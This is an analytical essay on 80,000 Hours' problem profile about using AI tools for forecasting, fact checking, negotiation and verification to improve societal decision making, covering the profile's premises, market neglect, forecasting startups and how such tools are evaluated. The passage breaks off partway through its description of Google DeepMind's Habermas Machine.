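# The 80,000 Hours profile on using AI to enhance societal decision making

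## What the profile argues and where the argument comes from

80,000 Hours is a British non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Much of its advice is about which problem to work on. It keeps a public list of the global problems it considers most pressing and publishes "problem profiles", articles that explain a problem, give the reasons for and against working on it, and suggest how to start. Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote one of these profiles, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, which 80,000 Hours published in September 2025. Qureshi argues that some people should speed up work on AI tools that help society coordinate and find out what is true, so that the tools are in use before the most dangerous AI arrives.

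80,000 Hours picks problems by their scale, how few people already work on them and how solvable they look. Since April 2025 it has concentrated on the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. It rates Qureshi's topic "Sometimes recommended", meaning that it would like more people to work on the problem but thinks a reader might do more good on one of its top priorities. The website lists the topic under "Emerging priorities", with space governance and the moral status of digital minds, and separately from core problems such as engineered pandemics. The article has the label "medium-depth", and Qureshi called it an introductory resource in *AI for societal decision making*, the post that announced it.

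In 2017, before generative AI, 80,000 Hours published an article on improving decision making in important institutions, which doesn't discuss AI tools. In June 2025 the organisation removed that article from its problem list, along with those on global priorities research and on building effective altruism, the movement to which 80,000 Hours belongs. The staff explained in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* that all three were "meta" problems, which concern people's ability to solve other problems, and that they had never been sure how to rank these against the problems they were meant to help with. The same revision put AI-enabled power grabs near the top and made room for more speculative challenges that AGI might raise. Three months later decision making returned in a narrower form, tied to AI. The same difficulty with ranking applies to the new version, since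 a fact checker or a forecast is also useful mainly for what people do with it.

### The five premises

Qureshi does not number her premises, but the argument has five.

1. Institutions make costly mistakes because they get facts wrong, predict badly or fail to coordinate.
2. AGI could compress a century of progress into a decade, which would raise the stakes of decisions and cut the time for making them.
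3. AI tools can correct these failures.
4. People who set out to do so can make the tools arrive earlier than they otherwise would.
5. Even a few months gained could matter a great deal.

Qureshi's evidence about institutions is a handful of well-known failures: the decades in which institutions ignored climate scientists, the weak response to early warnings of COVID-19, and wars that every side came to regret. A footnote adds the political scientist James Fearon's explanation that leaders often fight when a less damaging settlement exists because they have trouble sharing information or making commitments that the other side can rely on. These failures do not all have the same remedy. Governments that ignored climate scientists had the facts but lacked a reason to act or a way to act together, and a better fact checker would have supplied neither. Qureshi allows for this when she separates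 misunderstanding a problem from knowing about it and failing to respond. She does not estimate how many failures are of each kind, though the value of the tools depends heavily on this.

Qureshi bases the claim about speed on Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's article *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and does not repeat its argument. She lists what leaders might face at such a pace: a new population of very capable agents whose goals may differ from ours, an economy that runs mostly on AI labour, weapons that AI systems develop faster than anyone can study them, and disputes over who controls it all. She has not committed to an early date for these changes, and her 80,000 Hours articles include a June 2025 post titled *3 reasons AGI might still be decades away*. If AGI is that far off, the tools would still be useful but much less urgent.

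The claim that AI tools can correct the failures has the least support. Qureshi bases it on AI's general strengths, such as taking in more information than a person can, working faster, and practising one task millions of times. Her examples are the AI programs that have beaten the best human Go players and the "deep research" products from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which turn large numbers of sources into a coherent report. She concludes that tools that could seriously improve human decisions are within reach, and that developers could perhaps build some of them already. She cites no institution that made better decisions because it had such a tool.

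Go is also a doubtful guide. A Go program gets a result at the end of each game, while a minister may wait years to see whether a policy worked and never learn what the alternative would have done. Lukas Finnveden makes a similar distinction in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on Qureshi's reading list. He separates understanding the world (forecasting, policy, strategy, philosophy) from building technology (coding, robotics, biological research). People who build technology usually get quicker feedback, can use more exact mathematical models, and work on problems that are less political and easier to split into parts. Finnveden takes these differences as a reason to think that people could advance understanding separately. They are also a reason not to infer progress in understanding from progress in building technology.

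Qureshi offers more support for the claim that people can bring the tools forward. When she wrote, only a handful of projects were building such tools, while general AI agents were attracting billions of dollars of investment, so she expects easy gains. She adds that products often come long after the science that makes them possible. Researchers had proved the mRNA technology behind COVID-19 vaccines by the mid-2000s, yet the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The case shows that a workable technology can go unused for a long time. It is weaker evidence that a few motivated people could have shortened the wait, because the wait ended only after an emergency, when governments and companies spent very large sums.

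Qureshi calls her strategy a form of differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. In principle this covers slowing technologies down as well as speeding them up. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the article the profile draws on most, map the options in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). One can try to speed up or slow down either AI paradigms, the underlying ways of building AI, or particular applications. They choose to speed up applications. They argue that almost everyone welcomes a useful tool sooner, whereas delay has real downsides and makes opponents. A developer can also build a tool without anyone's permission, while a slowdown fails if a single competitor carries on. Qureshi gives much the same reasons. Vaintrob acknowledges in a podcast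 conversation with Moorhouse that the same freedom lets one careless group speed up something frightening.

The argument that small gains are worth a career depends on the premise that a few months can matter. Qureshi supports this premise with a hypothetical case in which verification tools come a few months early and let people settle safety commitments before dangerous systems exist. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt explain how such a small change in timing could matter. When AI improves quickly, its capabilities change a lot in a short time, so a small push can reverse the order in which a dangerous capability and its remedy appear. If a century of progress fits into a decade, six months bring as much progress as five years ordinarily would.

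Any lead a specialised tool gains may also be short, because the next general model may soon match it. The two authors accept this but reply that a brief lead is enough if it comes at a crucial time. That reply is reasonable, but a developer who starts work today has to guess when that time will be.

### Tools for knowing and tools for agreeing

Qureshi sorts AI decision-making tools by the failure they address. Epistemic tools help people learn what is true or likely to happen. AI fact checkers might judge disputed claims more reliably and impartially than people do. Forecasting systems could help institutions predict world events and model the effects of different policies. She also suggests a more speculative idea, tools for moral progress, which could help people reason through hard ethical questions and perhaps agree more often.

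Coordination tools help groups with differing interests reach and keep agreements. Negotiation tools would look for deals that benefit all sides, perhaps by simulating thousands of hours of bargaining before proposing one. Verification systems would monitor whether the parties comply. Structured transparency means sharing only the information a specific check requires, so one state could learn whether another is building a forbidden weapon without watching everything else it does.

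Vaintrob describes bargaining in which each party has an AI delegate that knows its preferences and what it is willing to disclose. The delegates could run through a vast number of drafts and come back with one for the humans to accept or refuse. That draft could be far more complicated than anything people would work out by hand. Human negotiators, by contrast, get through only a few full proposals because each one takes so much research and informal talk, and they often limit the number of parties for the same reason.

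Secrecy is a further obstacle. A nuclear state that reveals how much of its arsenal it would give up weakens its position if the talks fail. Vaintrob suggests a system that both sides trust with confidential information, which would report only a conclusion and then provably return to the state it was in before it received the secrets. Such a system could confirm that a data centre is not doing forbidden work without revealing its location. The proposal depends on proving that the system has retained none of the secrets, which Vaintrob treats as a problem that still needs work.

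Together, the tools could help society settle more of its factual disputes and let rivals sign agreements that mistrust now rules out. Qureshi mostly leaves readers to imagine that future. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes it in more detail in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series that 80,000 Hours has since added to the profile's reading list. Its researchers compare humanity's present course to landing on an unknown planet and opening the airlock without checking for air. In the "more sensible world", people notice how little they know and use AI to help them reason and coordinate. The researchers do not promise that this will be enough. Deep disagreements over values could remain, and humanity might still fail to meet its challenges, though carelessness would not be the cause.

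The series covers 19 technologies in five clusters. One technology would give anyone forecasts at the level of a superforecaster, someone with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts.

| Forethought's cluster | Technologies | Nearest tools in Qureshi's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Collective epistemics | Community notes for everything; highlighting of misleading rhetoric; track records for people and organisations; tests of AI systems for bias, sycophancy and manipulation; tracing where claims come from | Fact checkers |
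| Angels-on-the-shoulder | Recommender systems that serve users' long-term wishes; personalised learning; automated briefings; coaching for reflection; "guardian angels" that warn of a regrettable act | No direct match; coaching for reflection comes closest to tools for moral progress |
| Strategic awareness | Superforecaster-level answers on demand; scenario planning; automated research from open sources | Forecasting systems |
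| Coordination tech | Fast facilitation of group decisions; automated negotiation; a network that introduces people who should know each other | Negotiation tools |
| Assurance and privacy | Cheap, fast arbitration; confidential monitoring and verification; structured transparency for democratic accountability | Verification systems; structured transparency |

Forethought pays much more attention to private life than Qureshi, who mostly has institutions in mind. Its angels-on-the-shoulder help a single person who is about to send an angry message or waste an evening. It also covers facilitation of group decisions, which has no counterpart among Qureshi's examples. Both discuss structured transparency, but Qureshi's example is of parties who fear each other's weapons, while Forethought's is of citizens who want to hold institutions to account.

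Some of the sketches resemble existing tools. On the social network X, users can write a note that corrects a post or adds context, and X shows the note if enough readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots have begun to write notes too, which need the same approval from human readers, and they can do so before a false claim spreads. Forethought's *Design Sketches* on collective epistemics proposes extending the system to much of the internet. That is a far smaller step than building a machine that negotiates treaties, and we would learn little about one of these tools from evidence that the other works.

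### Where the ideas came from

Most of the argument comes from earlier, closely connected sources. Finnveden credits many of his ideas to Carl Shulman, who had discussed government and society after AGI on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, presented AI for epistemics as a business opportunity in *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, a post on Qureshi's reading list. For concrete projects, Qureshi refers readers to Finnveden's earlier list, *Project ideas*, in which he suggests that cheap AI investigations could produce overwhelming evidence on questions that society now has too little evidence to agree on.

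In his essay, Finnveden makes the fullest case for why knowledge matters so much here. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", since hardly anyone in power wants that outcome but many underestimate its likelihood. His own estimate of the probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. He is less sure that early work has lasting effects, and offers what he calls "decent plausibility arguments" for it. One is that people with poor methods for finding the truth cannot easily recognise better ones, so bad habits may persist. Another is that people may find it easier to support a new method before they know that it will contradict them.

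Finnveden discusses motives more frankly than Qureshi does. He writes that society knows less than its technology would allow, partly because political and self-serving incentives distort what people believe, and that these incentives will not disappear by themselves. Unwelcome answers from an AI tool help only if someone is willing to hear them, so he also wants work on how AI findings spread and how far people should trust them. He considers this at least as important as making AI better at finding things out.

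*AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Forethought published in March 2025, combined epistemics and coordination in a single programme. Qureshi acknowledges that she draws on it extensively. It contains both of her classes of tool, the point about small speed-ups, and much of her advice on what to do, such as collecting specialised data, designing benchmarks and removing barriers to adoption. Her own contribution is to turn a research agenda into advice for an individual, with the objections that person should weigh. Vaintrob and her Forethought colleague Rose Hadshar gave input on the profile, and 80,000 Hours names Forethought among the organisations whose research and advice inform its ranking of problems. Agreement between the two organisations is therefore not independent confirmation.

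Outside criticism could have made up for this, but nobody seems to have published a reply to the profile. Qureshi invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to report anything wrong or misleading through an anonymous survey. In May 2026 her announcement there still had no comments.

### How much work, and for how many people

The first difference between the profile and Forethought's article is scope. Forethought includes a third cluster of applications, such as automated AI safety research, better information security, and monitoring for pandemic pathogens, which it calls "risk-targeted" because they address particular dangers. Qureshi is enthusiastic about these but moves them to a footnote because they do not improve human decision making in general, and because 80,000 Hours covers some of them in its profiles on power-seeking AI and pandemics. The change is therefore mostly organizational.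 Vaintrob herself calls the third group "sort of a cop-out cluster", but she values it because people already work on these risks, so developers know who their users will be.

The two seem far apart on how many people should work on this. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) to make AI applications a focus now, and think the share could easily pass half once the applications are very important. Qureshi would like to see a few hundred people.

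The figures measure different things. Forethought's 30% covers all three clusters, so it includes researchers who automate AI safety experiments, whereas Qureshi's few hundred does not. The size of the field is also uncertain. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at about 1,000. 30% of that is 300, which nearly removes the disagreement with Qureshi. Elsewhere 80,000 Hours says that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing the risks of AI, so 30% could be up to 3,000. Vaintrob also calls the 30% "just a loose number", and guesses that it would mean at least five times as many people as were doing the work when she spoke.

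The two sides still disagree about how many people a young field can absorb. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect people to be able to build tools in parallel, whereas newcomers to policy work often compete for the same few opportunities to influence policy. They also think the area is under-explored for its importance, that early entrants gain most, and that whoever shapes these applications will direct far more thinking than human researchers could do alone. Qureshi thinks the field is immature, that nobody is sure what work is most useful, and that some of it could do harm. There are few jobs, so a newcomer may have to found a project. She therefore recommends the path to entrepreneurial people with good judgement about what to build. If the first few hundred do well, they can prepare the way for others.

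Both views can be right, because a field can have plenty of useful work without having many jobs. Forethought is advising a community on how to divide its effort, and much of its advice is for people to automate the work they already do, whereas Qureshi is advising individuals who might give up another job. She notes that the Forethought authors are more optimistic than 80,000 Hours about bringing in many more people, and acknowledges that 80,000 Hours may be underrating the problem.

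## Deciding whether a tool is worth building

Qureshi's 80,000 Hours profile gives three criteria for choosing a project. The market should offer little reward for building the tool, the work should be unlikely to advance dangerous AI capabilities, and the tool should be more useful for good than for harm, or at least hard to misuse. The first two are largely about timing, since a project does good by making the tool arrive sooner but does harm if it also speeds up dangerous capabilities. Qureshi admits that these criteria are much harder to apply than to state.

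### If companies would build it anyway

AI companies are racing to build models that reason well about almost everything, and other firms see money in products for particular tasks. Qureshi accepts that such commercial incentives usually reduce a project's counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. But a project might still finish first. Even if a competitor overtakes it, it may already have attracted investment or produced knowledge that brings later milestones forward. Companies may also neglect useful products that have few paying customers. Qureshi adds that people who wait for others to build the tools might get them only once AGI has arrived, too late to prevent a catastrophe.

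Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discuss the objection in more detail. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. A charity that pays for an application may only displace a company that would have paid for it, and progress then returns to its old path when the charity stops. Automation could later make the same work trivially easy to repeat. Or AI may change so much that the work no longer matters, as happened to older translation software when deep learning arrived. They conclude that a large and lasting boost is hard to achieve, but that a smaller one looks possible because markets can take a year or two to adjust.

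In its original article, Forethought guesses that a project could gain weeks or a few months for the most obviously lucrative applications, and many months or even years for those that are harder to imagine or sell.

When a non-profit enters a field, investors will probably invest less if it meets a demand that companies have already noticed (displacement), but they will invest more if it reveals a demand that companies had missed (compounding). Qureshi's argument about compounding is therefore strongest for the first convincing version of a tool that nobody yet sells.

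### What happened with forecasting

Qureshi thought companies might build AI forecasters without encouragement, for profitable uses such as financial trading. In August 2025, a month before her profile appeared, a London startup already building them, Mantic, announced $4 million in early funding, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). One of its founders had been a researcher at Google DeepMind, and its investors included the trading firm DRW. Mantic offered business and political leaders forecasts of supply-chain disruptions, geopolitical shocks and competitors' moves.

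In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander described the new products in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A forecast from the startup FutureSearch took five minutes, drew on 212 sources and cost $8 in credits. A team of human superforecasters would have charged tens of thousands of dollars for the same question and taken weeks. FutureSearch was open to the public, while its rival Preseen had a waiting list. Both companies had also used their systems to trade. FutureSearch reported beating the stock market by 25%. Preseen's founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. He did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had already made the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

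The best forecasting bots are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that professional forecasters beat the bots by a statistically insignificant margin. Few people expected this so soon. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Anyone who started building a forecasting tool in 2025 because the field looked neglected would have found it crowded before they finished. The decision to build should depend on how neglected a tool will be when it is ready, which is much harder to judge than how neglected it is now.

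The startups' lead over general AI models is also short. Alexander expected the large AI companies to copy them, since little protects a small firm whose product is mostly a better way of using someone else's model. In July he thought ordinary chatbots were nine to twelve months behind the startups. By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he put the gap at about six months. Six months could be valuable at a critical time, but commercial startups provided that lead, so a person who joined one to do good can take credit only for what the startup would not have achieved without them.

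### What the market leaves out

The questions that people bet on are one guide to demand. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that Mantic counted about 848,000 numerical questions that the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi and the forecasting website Metaculus had resolved in 2026. Removing duplicates left about 304,000. Removing sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices left 6,600, and removing trivial questions, such as how many views a video would get, left 3,900. For its own demonstration, Mantic made 100,000 forecasts of revenue and earnings for the companies in the S&P 500 share index, under 50 geopolitical and economic scenarios.

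Governments more often need to know what a policy would do. Prediction markets have been slow to offer such conditional questions because fewer customers want them and the markets must refund every bet if the condition never comes true. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts, but there is no good evidence that these forecasts work. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Building a better test of conditional forecasts may therefore be more useful than building another forecasting tool.

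Forecasters have also predicted AI progress poorly, which is a problem for a strategy that depends on anticipating it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had been among the most mistaken. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI had solved one by the end of November. But investors would pay a great deal to know how fast AI will improve, so companies already have a reason to work on these forecasts. The poor results therefore seem to reflect the difficulty of the problem, and aren't enough to show that the market has neglected it.

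A large industry can still neglect some customers. When Moorhouse objected in their podcast conversation that AI companies would pay billions for cybersecurity anyway, Vaintrob replied that governments and biology companies were investing too little in it. The same could be true of forecasting, since a health ministry can't turn a good prediction into money within days the way a trading firm can.

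Public tests are easy to neglect too, because every developer benefits from them and none has much reason to pay. The funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $532,400 to Metaculus for tournaments that compare language models with people. Mantic has since tested a model on questions from a Metaculus tournament, and cites its Metaculus results as evidence of its skill. This is the kind of compounding Qureshi has in mind, though nobody knows how much later the startups would have appeared without the tournaments.

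Tools for ethical reasoning, Qureshi's other example of a gap, meet the first criterion more easily than any forecasting tool. But forecasts sell partly because buyers can check them against events. Ethical advice can't be checked this way, which discourages buyers and leaves developers unsure whether a new version reasons better or is just more persuasive.

### Could the work bring the danger closer?

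Work on these tools might add to the knowledge, excitement and investment that drive AI forward, bringing AGI sooner and leaving less time to prepare. Qureshi worries that better forecasting could also make AI systems better planners, and that systems which excel at planning could disempower humans.

She replies that a small project adds almost nothing to the billions of dollars already going into AGI, but could make a large difference to society's ability to decide wisely. Developers can also choose safer tools, such as fact checkers, over ones that rely on strategic planning or persuasion. If the tools greatly improve how society handles its biggest problems, they could be worth building even if they speed up dangerous AI somewhat.

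The point about money is convincing for a fact checker that runs on an existing model. It is less convincing for a new training method, which a rich company can copy and apply on a far larger scale. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt regard some applications, such as negotiation tools, as peripheral to core AI progress. These can hasten AGI only by adding to the general excitement, and may delay it slightly by drawing talented people away from other AI work. (Drawing them away helps only if they would otherwise have made AI more capable, not if they leave safety research.) Other applications have spillovers, since a system that automates research in one field may help to automate another. For these, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would compare the benefit of having the application early with how much better prepared the world would be if AI progress as a whole came later.

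Forecasting could fall on either side. The blog post *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* criticises AI companies for focusing on coding and mathematics when they use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In the author's view, the method loses its generality when the tasks are short and self-contained. If forecasting can restore that generality, better training for forecasting models could also produce better general models.

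One obstacle is that real events give noisy rewards. In a simulation by Mantic, an overconfident forecast scored higher than a well-calibrated one 60% of the time, although the calibrated forecast scored much better on average. A model that learns from single outcomes may therefore learn to be overconfident. Mantic's remedy is to base part of the reward on a reference forecast from several leading models. It published this method with Thinking Machines, so any AI company can now try it. A startup that only gives an existing model better instructions and search tools reveals much less, even if it sells the same product. So a developer should apply the second criterion to the method as well as to the kind of tool.

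### A timing example

As an invented example of how the two criteria combine, suppose that companies would deliver a tool in month 24, and that the danger it guards against is equally likely to arrive at any time between months 12 and 36. Half of that period falls after month 24, so the tool has a 50% chance of coming first.

Now suppose that a project has a 30% chance of success and would deliver the tool in month 20. Sixteen of the 24 possible months would then lie after the tool's arrival, which raises its chance of coming first to 67%. The expected gain is

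0.3 × (16/24 − 12/24) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

If the project also brings the danger forward, whether or not it succeeds, the whole range of dates moves earlier. Each month takes 1/24, about 4.2 percentage points, off the gain, and each day takes about 0.14 points. Hastening the danger by a day therefore leaves nearly all of the gain, but hastening it by 1.2 months cancels the gain. Since 1.2 months is also how far the project brings the tool forward on average (30% of four months), a project is worthwhile in this model if it brings the tool forward by more, on average, than it brings the danger forward. It is hard to see how one small company could hasten AGI by five weeks, which supports Qureshi's reply about money, but a training method that the whole industry copied might do so.

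The model leaves out every other way of preparing for the danger. Safety researchers and legislators also lose time if the danger comes sooner, so hastening it does more harm than these figures suggest. The omission matters most when the tool is unreliable. If the tool averts the danger only one time in ten when it arrives first, the project's benefit falls from 5 points to half a point, while the harm to other preparations stays the same. However, faster AI progress would probably bring the tool forward too, and the model also leaves this out. The uniform range also makes any four months within it equally valuable. Someone sure that the danger would come after month 30 would expect no benefit from this project.

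### The kinds of work

Qureshi's most direct suggestion is to join or found an organisation that builds the tools. These organisations need engineers and people who can make demonstrations, design interfaces, study what users want and run operations. Others could design benchmarks, collect records of past mistakes in forecasting or negotiation, develop technology that eases worries about privacy, or set up databases for projects to share resources. People who cannot start yet could learn to run a company, become experts in a field such as diplomacy, or join an institution that may later need the tools.

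Forethought groups the ways to speed up an application into four levers:

- **Data** covers specialised examples to train on and ways to grade a model's answers. A good benchmark lets a model practise automatically and gives developers a target, so a prize for better benchmarks might achieve more than collecting data directly.
- **Scaffolding** means the instructions, tools and procedures that developers put around a model. Forethought includes further training of the finished model under this lever.
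- **Compute** is the processing power that AI companies and governments could devote to a beneficial application if someone persuaded them.
- **Non-AI barriers** include clumsy interfaces, poor reputations and weak privacy protection.

Qureshi's list has close matches for data and non-AI barriers, but none for scaffolding or compute.

Mantic's results show how much data and scaffolding can improve a model's forecasts. In March 2026, Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* described how Mantic, a startup, trained gpt-oss-120b, a freely available model, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" Mantic's research agents gathered background on each question, and the model used special tools to express its uncertainty. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models in the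 comparison, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Without the research and the tools, training added only 3 points, and the trained model still scored below 38.6. Scaffolding therefore contributed more than training did. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after its autumn 2025 bot tournament and concluded that scaffolding choices matter much more once everyone uses a leading model.

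Eight months later Mantic was training a different model, which did its own research. The company had run short of public questions, so it generated 45,000 from the news. It also built an archive, including 1.32 terabytes of past versions of Wikipedia, that shows the model only what people could have known on a given date. The training run would have taken about nine years with ordinary access to outside databases. The new model was roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium setting and cost one-fifteenth as much per forecast.

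Mantic replaced its model within a year but still needed dated questions and sources. This fits the advice of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, who prefer high-quality datasets to scaffolding for a particular model because datasets are more likely to stay useful as AI changes.

### When AI does the development

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) discusses what happens when AI systems do most of the work of building such tools. Two years earlier, models were too weak. Now many useful tools could run on existing models, and the main thing missing is the effort to build them. As AI takes over research and software development, it will supply that effort, and anyone with a large compute budget could build a strong tool quickly. The main constraints would then be compute, users' trust, and a reliable way to tell whether a tool is right.

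Writing software now is less valuable if AI will soon be able to write it quickly. If an AI system could reproduce a startup's product in a few days two years from now, the startup's lasting contribution would be the use people made of the product in the meantime, and any data or reputation it had built up. Work that depends on people keeps its value better. A researcher can start recording a team's discussions today, or collect human judgements about what wise decisions look like, and additional AI labour may not speed this up much. Forethought also wants people to persuade AI companies, governments and large philanthropic funders to pay for good tools. It suggests that organisations with good motives but little money could test epistemic tools in public, which may cost less than building them and would give richer developers a reason to improve their tools.

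Forethought's advice differs from one tool to another. Forecasting already has investors and a clear measure of success, and a good track record should attract users. The most useful contribution to forecasting may be models trained only on text from before a fixed date, so that researchers can test methods on later events. Mantic's archive serves a similar purpose, but it belongs to one company. By Qureshi's first criterion, an open equivalent would be a better project than another forecaster.

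There are good reasons to start early on tools that track misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of. They would lose this advantage if compute became the main requirement, because anyone can buy compute. Early tools also shape what people rely on, so a poor one could keep its users after better ones appear. Qureshi also considers fact checkers among the safer applications to build. The case for building now is therefore stronger for a fact checker than for a general-purpose forecaster, provided its developers can show that it deserves users' trust.

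## Testing whether a tool improves judgement

Saying that one of these tools works could mean that it gives accurate answers, that people judge better when they use it, or that institutions make better decisions because they have it. Most published tests measure the tool's accuracy, and a few measure its users' judgement. Qureshi's argument depends mainly on institutions making better decisions, but nobody seems to have published a controlled test of such a tool on an institution's real decisions.

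### Forecasting

Forecasts are the easiest judgements to score because we eventually learn what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

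The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and says so can expect to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 100% instead, she can expect 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses this measure in ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of AI systems and superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The others are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and these more often require judgement about a one-off event. The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Newer AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts every score for the difficulty of the questions.

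*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 points in early 2026. The AI systems scored 0.102, the same as someone who always gives 68% to the outcome that happens. The superforecasters' score corresponds to about 71%. Based on the previous year's trend, the researchers expected the AI systems to catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

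AI systems appear to have matched superforecasters sooner than expected. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI to do so. The institute warned that its comparison relies on an extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

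In *Not So Fast*, the forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the AI systems had kept improving while the human baseline stayed fixed. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally do better in teams that argue and revise. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The company also complained that some of the "market" questions needed little judgement, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

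Another objection is that ForecastBench gives contestants a good forecast with each market question, namely the market's own price from ten days before the deadline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the deadline and found that 442 did significantly worse, and that none did demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. This comparison is a little harsh, because the deadline price reflects ten more days of news. But 75% of the entries on the public leaderboard also failed to beat the older price supplied with the question.

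ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to an index on which higher is better and a constant 50% earns 50. Dominus's figures for market questions, from August 2026, show how much the hint is worth:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's own runs of AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
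| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the objection does not overturn the finding of parity. The best people and the best AI system both seem to add something to the market's estimate. But because both had market prices to work from, their scores are a poor guide to questions that no market covers, which are often the ones a government needs answered. The models in the top row lacked the search tools that competitors use, so 51.5 probably understates what an AI system can do without seeing a market price.

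Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by recruiting professional forecasters for each tournament. In summer 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where zero is a tie, when Wilson compared ten of them with a team of the ten best bots. The p-value was 0.935, which means two equally good teams would usually finish at least that far apart by chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals in the 2026 comparison still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so a buyer who picks a bot at random should not expect expert accuracy.

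The questions in these tournaments are short-term. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, all 297 scored questions concerned events that would be settled by May. The results support the claim that the best AI systems are accurate about the next few months, but they don't show whether anyone who read a forecast judged or acted any better.

### What happens if we act?

The conditional forecasts that governments need are harder to score. A minister wants to know what will happen if the government does X and if it does not, but only one of the two can happen. The forecast for the other is never scored, and nobody can observe the difference between the two outcomes, which is what matters to the minister.

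Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes simply because a bad economy helps the opposition win.

An invented case shows how large this error can be. Suppose that one winter in five brings severe flu, and that the government closes schools in 80% of severe winters but only 5% of mild ones. Closing schools always helps. It cuts the chance of a high death toll from 80% to 60% in a severe winter and from 10% to 5% in a mild one. But 80% of closures happen in severe winters, so the correct forecast for "if the schools close" is

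0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%.

Only 5% of the winters with open schools are severe, so the correct forecast for "if the schools stay open" is 13.5%. A tool that gave both figures would earn an excellent Brier score, but a minister who compared them would conclude that closures cause deaths.

The remedy is to forecast the effect separately for each kind of winter. Real decisions involve many background conditions, and ten of them with two values each make 1,024 combinations. That is too many for a human team to forecast, but an AI system could do it for somewhat more money. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but he knows of no studies of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. This provides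 the missing comparison, but only for a world with fixed rules.

### Group decisions

Researchers can also make the missing comparison with people by giving a tool to some small groups and withholding it from others. The best-known tool of this kind is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

1. Each member of a group privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
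2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
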